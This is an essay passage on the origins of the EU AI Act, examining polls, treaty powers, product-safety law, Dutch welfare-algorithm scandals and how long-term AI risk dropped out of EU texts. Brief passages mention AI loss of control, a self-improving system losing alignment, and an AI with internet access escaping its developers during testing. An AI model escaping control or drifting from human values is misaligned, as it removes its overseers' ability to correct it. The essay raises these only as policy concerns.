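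The memorable events in Europe were scandals. Sunstein, drawing on Vogel's earlier work, writes that a wave of food crises in the 1990s, above all mad cow disease, killed about a hundred people and led the public to lose much of its trust in the authorities. Europeans then became warier of GM food, which had nothing to do with the disease. In France, officials had also failed to protect haemophiliacs from blood contaminated with HIV. Chance can play a large part in which risks a country fears. One small event can lead two similar countries to fear different things, because fear spreads from person to person and like-minded people who talk to each other tend to end up with more extreme views. Sunstein calls this a hypothesis, because nobody had the comprehensive international data to test it.

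Climate change is hard for the theory to explain, because its worst harms are far in the future and difficult to picture, yet European governments wanted to act. Sunstein answers that people also roughly compare costs and benefits, and that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, looked like a worse bargain for Americans than for Europeans. In polls from the late 1990s, 59 per cent of Americans supported the treaty, but 52 per cent said they would not support it if it cost the average household $50 a month. If costs work the same way for AI, the country with the most valuable AI companies should be the least willing to restrict them. Europe, which has far fewer, should have lost little by controlling frontier models, so this part of the theory makes its early neglect of them harder to understand.

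Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue against Sunstein that cultural worldviews pervade the public's judgements of risk. Sunstein accepts that culture matters. He might say that people who already favour environmental protection remember oil spills, while opponents remember expensive regulations that achieved little. But he thinks that memorable events also shape worldviews.

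The availability heuristic explains reasonably well why AI policy addressed everyday harms first. Anyone can picture a hiring tool rejecting a woman, and there is no past extinction to remember. But Americans can picture that rejection just as easily, so the heuristic explains a difference between the continents only if Europeans had different events in mind. The Hyposcenia experiment also suggests that a danger can feel likely because it is easy to imagine, and films have given people everywhere vivid images of murderous machines. The same heuristic could therefore have explained a policy that put catastrophic risk first.

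### Americans worry more about AI in daily life

If Europeans were generally more nervous about new technology, polls about AI ought to show it. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same question to people in 25 countries in 2025. It asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and they could answer that they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States, whom Pew interviewed between January and April, and 5,023 Americans, who answered in June. These are the percentages for the United States and the ten European countries:

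| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |

No European country was more worried than the United States, and only Italy and Greece came close. Germany, whose clean-air law had required precaution since the 1970s, was the least worried of the eleven countries.

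The gap looks smaller, though, when people who were equally concerned and excited are added to those who were mainly concerned. The total is then 88 per cent in the United States and 82 per cent in Germany. Germans were much more likely to have mixed feelings, but few were mainly excited. Pew also interviewed Europeans by telephone, while Americans could answer online, and people sometimes answer differently when speaking to an interviewer.

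More recent polls also show that Americans are unusually worried. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults the same question, and 52 per cent were mainly concerned. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share at 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. The share rose to 52 per cent in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since.

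Pew also surveyed 37 countries in 2026 and found that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income ones (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). The United States was the third most pessimistic country about work, with 71 per cent expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

Vogel's first explanation, that European rules became stricter because the European public was more alarmed, does not fit AI. Americans are more alarmed about AI than Europeans, yet it was the EU that passed the law. Party politics and different official attitudes to mistakes could still explain this, as could causes unrelated to precaution.

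European rules might also be one reason why Europeans worry less. Across the nine EU countries in the 2025 survey, a median of 54 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. Only 44 per cent of Americans trusted their own country to do so, and 47 per cent did not. Germans and the Dutch trusted the EU most and worried relatively little, while Greeks and Italians were among the least trusting and worried a lot. The French and the Poles fit this pattern less well, because they also had little trust in the EU but were only moderately worried. It is also possible that trust does not reduce worry, and that people who like AI are simply more relaxed about who regulates it. If trust does reduce worry, low public anxiety in Germany is not evidence that Germans want weak rules.

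Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, which suggests that fear of AI is not concentrated among technology enthusiasts. In many countries, women were more likely than men to be worried, and older people more likely than younger people. Executives who warn of catastrophe while building frontier models are therefore unusual, and their fears are distinct from the general American unease.

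### Worry about AI and belief in extinction

People who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI may fear job loss, fake videos, or human extinction. Since the question is about AI in daily life, extinction is probably not the first thing they think of. The 50 per cent figure does not establish that half of Americans expect a catastrophe, or that Germans dismiss the possibility.

According to GZERO Media (2026), a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance about whether AI would make society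 better or worse, followed by the French, the British and the Germans.

Many ordinary people evidently worry about losing control of AI. But GZERO Media reports only a combined result for all 15 countries, which doesn't show whether the fear is more common in France or the United States. Fear of losing control is also different from fear of extinction.

To measure belief in extinction from AI, a pollster would have to ask separately whether AI could cause it, how likely that is and how soon, and whether governments should put it ahead of other problems. People who say extinction is possible may think the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. Even those who think it is one in ten might prefer governments to work on unemployment, if they believe nothing can be done about extinction.

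Even perfect polls would be poor evidence of why European officials chose to focus on product safety and fundamental rights. The opinions Pew measured in 2025 came too late to influence the Commission's 2021 proposal. Polls from the right year would also be hard to interpret because, as Sunstein points out, a law can itself draw people's attention to a danger. Europeans may worry about biased algorithms partly because their politicians spent years legislating against them. The Act also does not simply reflect the public's fears. Job losses are among the most common fears about AI, yet the Act regulates the software that chooses between job applicants and does not stop an employer from replacing its whole workforce with software.

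## Why did the EU write its AI law as product safety law?

The EU wrote the AI Act as product safety law largely because it has strong powers over its internal market and no general power to legislate for human rights or national security. It also had a well-tested system for regulating goods such as toys and lifts, which sorts products by their intended use. That system had no category for a model that people can use for almost anything, so the European Commission's 2021 draft barely covered the models that most people who fear an AI catastrophe worry about. Legislators later filled part of this gap under the same powers, so the treaties had not forced the Commission to leave it.

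### What the treaties allow

The EU may act only where its member states have given it the power in a treaty, a rule called conferral, whereas a national parliament can usually legislate on any subject that its constitution does not put off limits. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that how much power the EU has varies by subject. The EU alone governs trade policy, for example, but it shares power over consumer protection with the member states, and in cultural policy it can only support what they do.

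The AI Act has its legal basis in two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the internal market, in which goods and services move freely between member states. Article 16 covers personal data protection. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal treats Article 114 as the main basis and uses Article 16 only for specific rules on personal data, notably limits on how the police may use live facial recognition in public places.

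To use Article 114, the Commission had to show an obstacle to trade between member states. It argued that some of them were already considering their own rules to make AI safe and compatible with fundamental rights. Suppose a Dutch company sells software that screens CVs. If France required one test for bias, Germany required another and Italy banned such software, the company would have to adapt its product for each country or stop exporting it. A single EU law would remove that obstacle and could also protect job applicants.

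EU judges check that the market reason is genuine. In 2000 they annulled a directive against tobacco advertising, partly because some of its bans, such as those on ads on café ashtrays and parasols, did nothing to help trade. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, think parts of the AI Act could be vulnerable to a similar challenge, because its two legal bases may not support rules on AI in the public sector or rules with aims unrelated to the market.

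Article 114 therefore ties the EU's agenda partly to what national governments are planning. In 2021 they were thinking about safety and fundamental rights. If several of them had been drafting laws against loss of control over AI, the Commission could have made the same argument about a fragmented market.

National security is harder for the EU to regulate because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The Commission's draft excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from that November, added an explicit exclusion for national security, and the final Act contains both exclusions.

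These exclusions remove only part of the catastrophic risk from the Act's scope. The Act excludes an army's targeting software and any system that an intelligence agency uses only for national security, but it covers a commercial chatbot that could help a terrorist design a pathogen, because a company sells the chatbot to the public for other purposes. The division of powers may have influenced who took part in the drafting more than what the Act covers. Experts on biological weapons and hostile states mostly work for national governments, while the Commission officials who wrote the AI Act had experience in regulating markets.

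### How a toy gets its CE mark

In 1985 European governments changed how they harmonised the rules for goods, because their joint legislation had become too detailed. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the new method, which limited legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The EU strengthened the checks on products in 2008 and called the result the New Legislative Framework. For a toy, it works roughly like this:

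1. Legislators set the essential requirements. A toy must not choke or poison a child, for instance.
2. The Commission asks European standards organisations, which are private bodies, to turn the requirements into technical standards. These might specify how large a part has to be so that a small child cannot swallow it. Manufacturers may ignore the standards and prove safety in another way, but if they follow them, authorities presume that the toy complies.
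3. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product and the company's own safety procedures meet the requirements. For some products, an independent organisation has to do this.
4. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the toy and may sell it anywhere in the EU.
5. National market surveillance authorities check toys that are already on sale. They can demand the manufacturer's documents, order changes or have the toy recalled.

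The EU's system for products such as toys relies heavily on manufacturers, on the theory that they know their products best. EU law on medicines is stricter, because a public authority examines the evidence for a new drug before anybody may sell it. Medicines law is also based on Article 114, the EU's power over the internal market. So although Article 114 gave the Commission a reason to write a law about products, it did not oblige the Commission to choose the system for toys over something closer to the system for drugs.

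### The four tiers of the 2021 proposal

The Commission compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, an approach it described as "limited to the minimum necessary requirements". The proposal sorted uses of AI into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
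|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring by public authorities; subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk | AI safety parts in machinery or medical devices; software that selects job applicants | The developer must go through the product safety procedure |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |
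| Minimal | Spam filters; video games | No new obligations |

The minimal tier contained the vast majority of AI systems, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*. Most of the law's text dealt with the high-risk tier. This tier included safety parts of products that already needed an independent assessment, such as certain medical devices. It also included a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and border control, where the Commission was mainly concerned about fundamental rights.

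The Commission wrote that it chose the systems on this list because their risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". That is a much shorter horizon than the ten or twenty years in its own guidance on precaution. Because this rule covers only present and near-term risks, the Commission could have left out a hypothetical superintelligence without ever discussing it.

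Kaminski and Selbst think European precaution only partly explains the AI Act. Article 1 of the final Act lists improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI before protection from harm. The bans are narrow, and most of the other rules are based on the assumption that developers can reduce a system's risks enough to sell it. Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, compares this with EU environmental law, which requires developers of certain projects to assess the effects, with public participation, before they get permission to build. AI developers mostly assess their systems in private and then put them on the market.

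### A CV tool and a general-purpose model under the draft

Under the 2021 draft, the developer of the hiring tool that learned to mark down women would have started with its intended purpose, meaning the use the developer has in mind and describes in the instructions and advertising. That purpose was filtering job applications. The draft listed employment as a sensitive area, so the tool would have been high-risk.

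The developer then had to set up a risk management system and examine the training data for bias, which should have drawn attention to ten years of decisions that favoured men. It also had to test the tool's accuracy, explain its limits to employers, and design it to keep records and allow human oversight. After checking its own compliance, the developer could attach the CE mark, enter the tool in a public EU database and sell it in all the member states. Employers had to follow the instructions and monitor how the tool performed.

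If the tool still discriminated, the developer had to report this to the authorities as soon as it found out, and a market surveillance authority could order it to fix or withdraw the tool. The rejected woman had no claim under the draft itself. As Smuha and Yeung point out, it gave no rights to the people on whom companies and governments use AI. She would have had to sue under discrimination law. (The final Act allows people to complain to a market surveillance authority and, in some cases, to demand an explanation of a decision.)

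Now take a large general-purpose model. Its developer has trained it on a vast collection of text, and customers use it to write emails, translate contracts, fix software and answer questions about chemistry. Going through the same steps produces very different results:

- The model is not a prohibited practice, because its developer does not offer it for social scoring or anything else on that list.
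- It is not a safety component of a machine or a medical device.
- It is not on the list of sensitive uses. An employer could ask it to rank CVs, but its developer did not build or advertise it for that purpose.
- If the developer offers it as a chatbot, users must learn that they are talking to a machine.

The developer therefore has one duty, and only if it offers a chatbot. This would be true even if the model could give a novice good advice on growing a dangerous virus. The draft required developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for high-risk systems, such as the CV tool, and a system became high-risk because of its intended purpose. Nobody intends a chatbot for making viruses, so the developer would not have had to consider that misuse, even though its model is far more capable than the CV tool.

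The draft could regulate the model indirectly. If another company used the model to build a product for screening CVs, the product would be high-risk and that company would be responsible for it. But the company might have no access to the model's training data, and could hardly check the data for bias. It would also have no reason to test whether the product could provide information about viruses.

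The Commission also could not have solved the problem by updating the list. The draft allowed it to add new uses only within areas already on the list, such as employment or policing, and a model with no particular use does not belong to any of them.

The Council's compromise text of November 2021 made the gap explicit. It stated that general-purpose AI systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of its requirements. This was a logical reading of the draft, but after the release of ChatGPT a year later, legislators reversed course and wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.

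Sorting by intended purpose makes sense for most goods. Anyone who knows that a lift carries people between floors can list most of the ways it might hurt them. According to Kaminski and Selbst, the drafters had in mind AI systems that one company develops and another uses for a particular purpose. The danger from a general-purpose model depends much more on its capabilities, which its developer may not know until after training. Two models with the same advertised uses could differ enormously in how much they would help someone attack a power grid.

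### Can a product standard protect a right?

Many lawyers doubt that product safety law suits even the CV tool. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights law, and argue that the combination can fail if regulators overlook the structural differences between the two kinds of law. In another version of the article, they call the Act a "medley" that may not deliver enough of either kind of protection.

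One difference is that rights are hard to measure. A post on the blog of the International Association of Constitutional Law, *The EU AI Act*, points out that rules for toys typically set limits on physical and chemical properties. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint and compare it with the limit, but there is no such unit for discrimination. Suppose the CV tool passes 30 per cent of men and 27 per cent of equally qualified women. A standard could allow that gap, as another standard allows a trace of lead, but a woman who failed because of her sex has suffered discrimination however small the average gap is. Kaminski and Selbst make the same point about EU law in general, where the question is normally whether somebody has violated a right, not how much measurable harm they have done.

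The final Act, like the draft, also leaves it to the developer of a high-risk system to identify the risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Smuha and Yeung object that the people who could be harmed might judge that risk very differently. They add that most of the requirements concern technical performance, such as whether software works consistently and as described. A tool that treats women consistently can still treat them unfairly.

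The checks are weakest where rights are most at stake. Kaminski and Selbst found that AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedures of existing safety laws, often with an outside assessor, while developers may certify most systems on the list of sensitive uses themselves. In 2021 the Commission defended self-certification by arguing that the industry was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly finds that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety. These gaps are a reasonable excuse for temporary self-certification, but a poor one for permanently leaving the decision to the company that profits from the sale.

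Another objection is that the Act is not based on risk. Legislators wrote fixed lists of prohibited and high-risk uses without a published method for calculating risk. They did not weigh a system's benefits against its dangers, as EU law on medical devices does, and they left out military AI, which includes some of the most dangerous systems. Much of the sorting was political. While preparing the proposal, the Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The everyday harms on its list were more familiar than catastrophic ones, but it had not measured most of them precisely.

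The product safety approach has a good defence. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so a law that acts only after a complaint will miss most discrimination. Checks before a sale do not depend on complaints. If each country designed its own checks, companies would face up to 27 procedures and citizens would get unequal protection. The Commission argued that only common rules could prevent this, and that developers inside and outside the EU should have to meet the same requirements.

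Defenders can also say that the AI Act was never meant to protect rights by itself. The EU's Charter, its data protection law and national discrimination law still apply, and they give individuals legal claims that the Act mostly lacks. Ho-Dac, who volunteers on a French AI standards committee, argues that technical standards can make engineers consider rights while designing a system, when changes are still easy. She accepts that valid criticisms of the standards process need an answer. Standards organisations have little experience with fundamental rights, which no earlier law under the New Legislative Framework had named as a public interest to protect alongside health and safety.

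On balance, the defenders are right that the EU needed a single set of rules that applies before a system reaches the market. But as the critics argue, those rules did not have to place so much trust in developers. The EU could have required independent assessors to check software that decides who gets a job and still had one rulebook for all 27 countries.

The objections about measurement apply differently to catastrophic risk. Deaths are easy to count, and a risk of death is a safety risk in the traditional sense. But product safety law works best when engineers have seen many similar products fail, and nobody can set a limit for a type of failure that has never happened.

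### How much do legal powers explain?

The EU's powers are the main reason the AI Act is written in terms of products, providers and placing things on the market, and the main reason it leaves out armies and intelligence agencies. They don't explain why the EU paid so little attention to catastrophic risk.

The clearest evidence comes from the final Act of 2024, which includes duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators added these duties without a new treaty or treaty article, but they had to leave the product safety procedure to do so. Kaminski and Selbst note that conformity assessment does not apply to these models, and that the Commission's AI Office supervises them in place of the national authorities. The obstacle in 2021 was therefore the product safety system, which the Commission itself had chosen to borrow from the rules for toys and lifts.

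Article 114 could even have pushed the law toward a focus on catastrophic risk. It requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes measures on health, safety, consumers or the environment, and it does not mention fundamental rights. Preventing a pandemic fits that wording, and the precautionary principle, better than preventing biased hiring does.

The Commission might have struggled to justify such a rule in 2021, when hardly anyone used general-purpose models and member states had no conflicting laws about them. The argument was easier to make by 2023, when millions of Europeans were using ChatGPT and Italy's data protection authority had temporarily blocked it. So the treaty basis may have delayed rules on frontier models a little. But the Commission chose to prioritize harms that had already happened or soon would when it drew up its list. It did not propose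 rules on frontier models and then drop them on legal advice.

The behavior of national governments is another reason to doubt the legal explanation. France and Britain both have all the powers over security that the EU lacks, yet they used their AI summits for very different purposes, so having the power to act evidently does not determine what a government will worry about.

The market basis leaves one gap that matters for loss of control. Product safety law normally applies when a company puts something on the market, and the final Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before that point. This gap is harmless for toys, because a prototype in the designer's office cannot hurt children. But an AI system with internet access could escape its developers' control during testing, months before anyone offers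 it for sale.

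## Why did fundamental rights come first and long-term dangers drop out?

By the time the EU turned to AI, European lawyers had spent decades protecting people from computerised records and decisions, and they could point to thousands of people whom such decisions had recently harmed. Long-term dangers were on the agenda too. A draft report in the European Parliament raised concerns about the survival of the human species in 2016, and the Commission's expert group was still arguing about human-level AI in the last hour of its final meeting before adopting its ethics guidelines in 2019. Both concerns had too few defenders, and the final texts kept only traces of them.

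### From the German census to the GDPR

In 1983 West Germany planned a detailed census, under a law that let officials use the answers to correct local population registers. Some opponents recalled that the Nazi state had used population records to find its victims. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census and in December struck down part of the law. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what the state knows about them will change how they live, and may, for example, stay away from a demonstration if they expect officials to record who attends. The court therefore recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who may use data about them. It also held that no personal data are trivial once computers can combine them with other data.

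The judges worried that an ordinary government database could threaten freedom even if it worked as its designers intended. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009, follows the same reasoning by protecting personal data in its own article, next to the one on private life.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, also has a rule on automated decisions that goes back to a French law of 1978. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

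If the hiring tool rejects a woman before any recruiter has seen her name, Article 22 of the GDPR protects her. If a recruiter glances at the ranking and rejects everyone below fiftieth place, the employer can argue that a person made the decision. EU judges weakened that defence in December 2023, when they ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. She also has to find out that software was involved. Smuha and Morandini, in an analysis republished by The Decoder, describe the AI Act as an attempt to close gaps in laws such as the GDPR.

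The data protection tradition explains some of the AI Act's rights content better than the rest. Privacy law made it natural to see AI as a rights problem, but it provided a method for only a few of the rights that the Act protects. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) points out that companies had already worked with data protection principles under an earlier directive when the GDPR arrived, but had no such experience with most of the other rights in the Act.

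### The Dutch cases

Two Dutch cases gave European officials clear examples of how automated fraud detection could harm people. The first involved SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked government records to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The rules allowed it to combine 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and debt records. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret, so nobody outside the government could examine the model to establish whether it discriminated. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

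The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters, mostly during the 2010s. It often demanded back a whole year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, with Dutch citizenship as one of the indicators. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. The government promised each affected parent €30,000 and resigned in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

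The model only chose which applications officials would examine. Officials made the accusations, the penalties followed from a harsh reading of the law, and the courts upheld those penalties for years. With an unbiased model, the treatment would have been just as cruel, but spread more evenly. So the scandal is good evidence that software can direct official suspicion at foreigners, but weaker evidence that regulating AI would have prevented the disaster.

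The Dutch cases also came too late to have started Europe's focus on rights, since the expert group had already based its work on rights in 2018. The cases probably made that focus easier to defend. The Commission's 2021 list of high-risk uses included systems that help authorities grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, which closely matches the Dutch model.

Other countries had documented harms too. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in Florida courts wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. In August 2020 an algorithm in England lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days. Yet the United States passed no general AI law, and Britain later hosted a summit about frontier models. Documented harm therefore explains the EU's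 choice only in combination with the EU's existing law for dealing with such harm.

### A recital about the survival of the species

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur for the European Parliament's robotics report, so she wrote the draft and steered it through the Legal Affairs Committee. Her draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), warned in one recital that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if nobody prepared for this, it could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and so, perhaps, "to ensure the survival of the species".

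That was one recital among more than twenty, and it came with several hedges. The draft's main requests were about who pays when a robot causes damage, how to register advanced robots and whether to set up a European agency. In October 2016 members of the committee proposed these changes to the recital, in amendments published by the European Parliament:

| Member | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete the whole recital |
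| Axel Voss | Keep only the possibility that AI surpasses human intellect |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Call for close monitoring, and put the danger at "some future point" |
| Notis Marias | Say that AI could surpass human intellect "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Replace "a few decades" with a long-term perspective |

The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee tabled in January, combined Voss's cut with Delvaux's timescale. The recital now mentioned only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, so Parliament as a whole never voted on the survival wording. It adopted the resolution in February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

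None of the members published a reason for changing the recital. The final text also gained several phrases about not stifling innovation, so the three liberals who wanted to delete the recital may have been protecting industry. They may equally have thought the danger was fanciful. But Schaake and van Miltenburg also proposed replacing a recital about faulty code and hacked robots, which are not speculative dangers. Their replacement asked developers to build in security and ethics from the start and to accept legal liability, so they were hardly trying to free companies of responsibility.

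The European Parliament's final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), was in some ways more cautious than Delvaux's draft, which had asked for short-term checks on the results of research programmes. The adopted version called for research into possible long-term risks and for safety evaluations "in compliance with the precautionary principle" before robots reached the market. Parliament removed the draft's mention of the most dramatic consequence of losing control, but still considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times.

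Rights became more prominent in the text during the same months. Delvaux's draft already based its ethical framework on the Charter, and the final resolution added a recital on the challenges that machine learning poses for non-discrimination and due process. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, had proposed a recital on safeguards and human verification for automated decisions, to go directly after the one on survival. Parliament adopted his wording in full.

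### What happened to the expert group's long-term concerns

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group's 52 members included people who took long-term risks seriously. One was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype and co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. Another was the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose chapter *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* grew out of a lecture he gave at the European Parliament in October 2017.

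The High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft in December 2018 that began from fundamental rights. It gave a legal reason, the EU's commitment to rights in its treaties and Charter, and a practical one. Europeans had applied these rights for decades, so using them would reduce uncertainty for users, investors and innovators. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, gives another reason in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members ranged from trade unionists to software engineers and had to reach consensus on a subject as personal as ethics, and they could agree on rights.

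The draft ended its first chapter with a list of critical concerns: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons. The last item was "potential longer-term concerns", which came with a warning that it had been highly controversial and that members had not reached agreement. It gave three examples:

- artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experiences;
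- artificial moral agents, which would form their own moral judgements and act on them;
- general AI that improves itself without supervision, by developing successors that may be more powerful than it is.

The drafters called these scenarios speculative and possibly very unlikely, but wrote that the harm could in some cases be very high. They concluded that, under a risk-assessment approach, money should be spent on reducing the uncertainty. This resembles the Commission's own guidance on precaution, which did not treat a missing probability as a reason to do nothing. A footnote explained that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. But the passage did not mention human extinction, and the footnote on consciousness was mostly about the machines' own suffering.

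More than 500 people commented on the draft, and according to Smuha, they were divided over general AI in the same way as the group. The final guidelines of April 2019 still had a short paragraph on longer-term concerns that recommended regular reassessment. But the draft's examples of such concerns had moved to a footnote, with a note that many people considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the loss when they reported in *No red lines* that only the footnote remained.

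### The reasons that participants gave

Smuha writes that nearly everyone accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks, but they fought over whether general AI and artificial moral agents were such risks at all. Klöver and Fanta report that the section went too far for some members. They name the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who they say threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Such a threat carries a lot of weight under a consensus rule, because the group could drop a paragraph more easily than it could lose the members who objected to it.

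Metzinger blamed industry for much of what went wrong with the guidelines. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on text the group did not use, quotes his complaint that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an article quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay regulation. Still, he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject and that their grounding in European values was excellent.

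His charge is well supported for another part of the guidelines. Metzinger and another member, from the online retailer Zalando, had drawn up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and industry representatives pushed until the term was removed from the text. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies and their lobby groups, half of the total, and only four experts in ethics.

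By contrast, the evidence suggests that companies did not cause the long-term section to shrink. Smuha writes that opinions on general AI often did not depend on whether members came from industry, academia or civil society. As the group's coordinator, she had an interest in defending its work, but Klöver and Fanta, who were much more critical, name two academics as the main objectors. Companies may have welcomed the change, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

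Some of the red lines also returned. In June 2019 the same group advised the EU to explore binding rules on its critical concerns, and the Commission's 2021 proposal included rules on social scoring, facial recognition and chatbots, but self-improving AI did not return. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, had warned of a related gap after the Commission's 2020 white paper. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they objected that if only high-risk sectors faced checks, anything outside them could enter the market and cause harm in unexpected areas or some years later.

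### How a fundamental rights impact assessment works

The AI Act's most distinctive tool for protecting rights was not in the Commission's proposal. Parliament added it in 2023, and a narrower version became Article 27. It applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and they have to complete it before they first use the system. Suppose the Dutch tax authority wanted to introduce its risk model under the Act. It would have to:

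1. describe the procedure in which it will use the model, such as choosing benefit applications for fraud checks;
2. state how long and how often it will use it;
3. identify the groups of people whom the model is likely to affect, for example parents with low incomes or foreign passports;
4. set out the specific harms they could suffer, such as a false accusation of fraud;
5. explain how people will oversee the model;
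6. plan what to do if the harms occur, including how parents can complain.

The tax authority would then send the results to a market surveillance authority. Anyone who followed these steps honestly would have had to ask why citizenship was in the model. But the tax authority would not need anyone's approval to go ahead, and Article 27 does not require it to stop if the risks look serious. Parliament's version would have barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a plan to reduce the risks.

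Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so a supermarket chain could use the biased CV tool without an assessment, while a city council could not. The duty is one of the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027.

Nobody has much experience with this kind of assessment. Lewis and colleagues note that existing methods cover one right or a related group, such as data protection or disability, whereas Article 27 seems to require a review of every right that a system might affect. The assessment is also unsuited to finding catastrophic risks. A benefits office can work out which parents its model will affect, but it has no way to find out whether the underlying general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen.

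### Rights-based or risk-based law?

Many rights advocates would dispute that the AI Act put rights first. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, by Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta, argues that the Act departed from the GDPR's rights-based approach and that this undermines the Act's protection of human rights. Hidvegi was a member of the Commission's expert group, and she and Leufer worked for Access Now, a digital rights organisation.

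Under the GDPR, a person can ask a bank or a bakery for a copy of the data it holds on her without having to show that it is dangerous. The AI Act, by contrast, reserves most duties for systems in its upper risk tiers. If legislators leave a harmful use out of those tiers, its victims lose most of the Act's protection, although they have the same rights as everyone else. Smuha and Morandini made a similar criticism of the 2021 proposal, arguing that it did not deliver the rights-based approach it promised.

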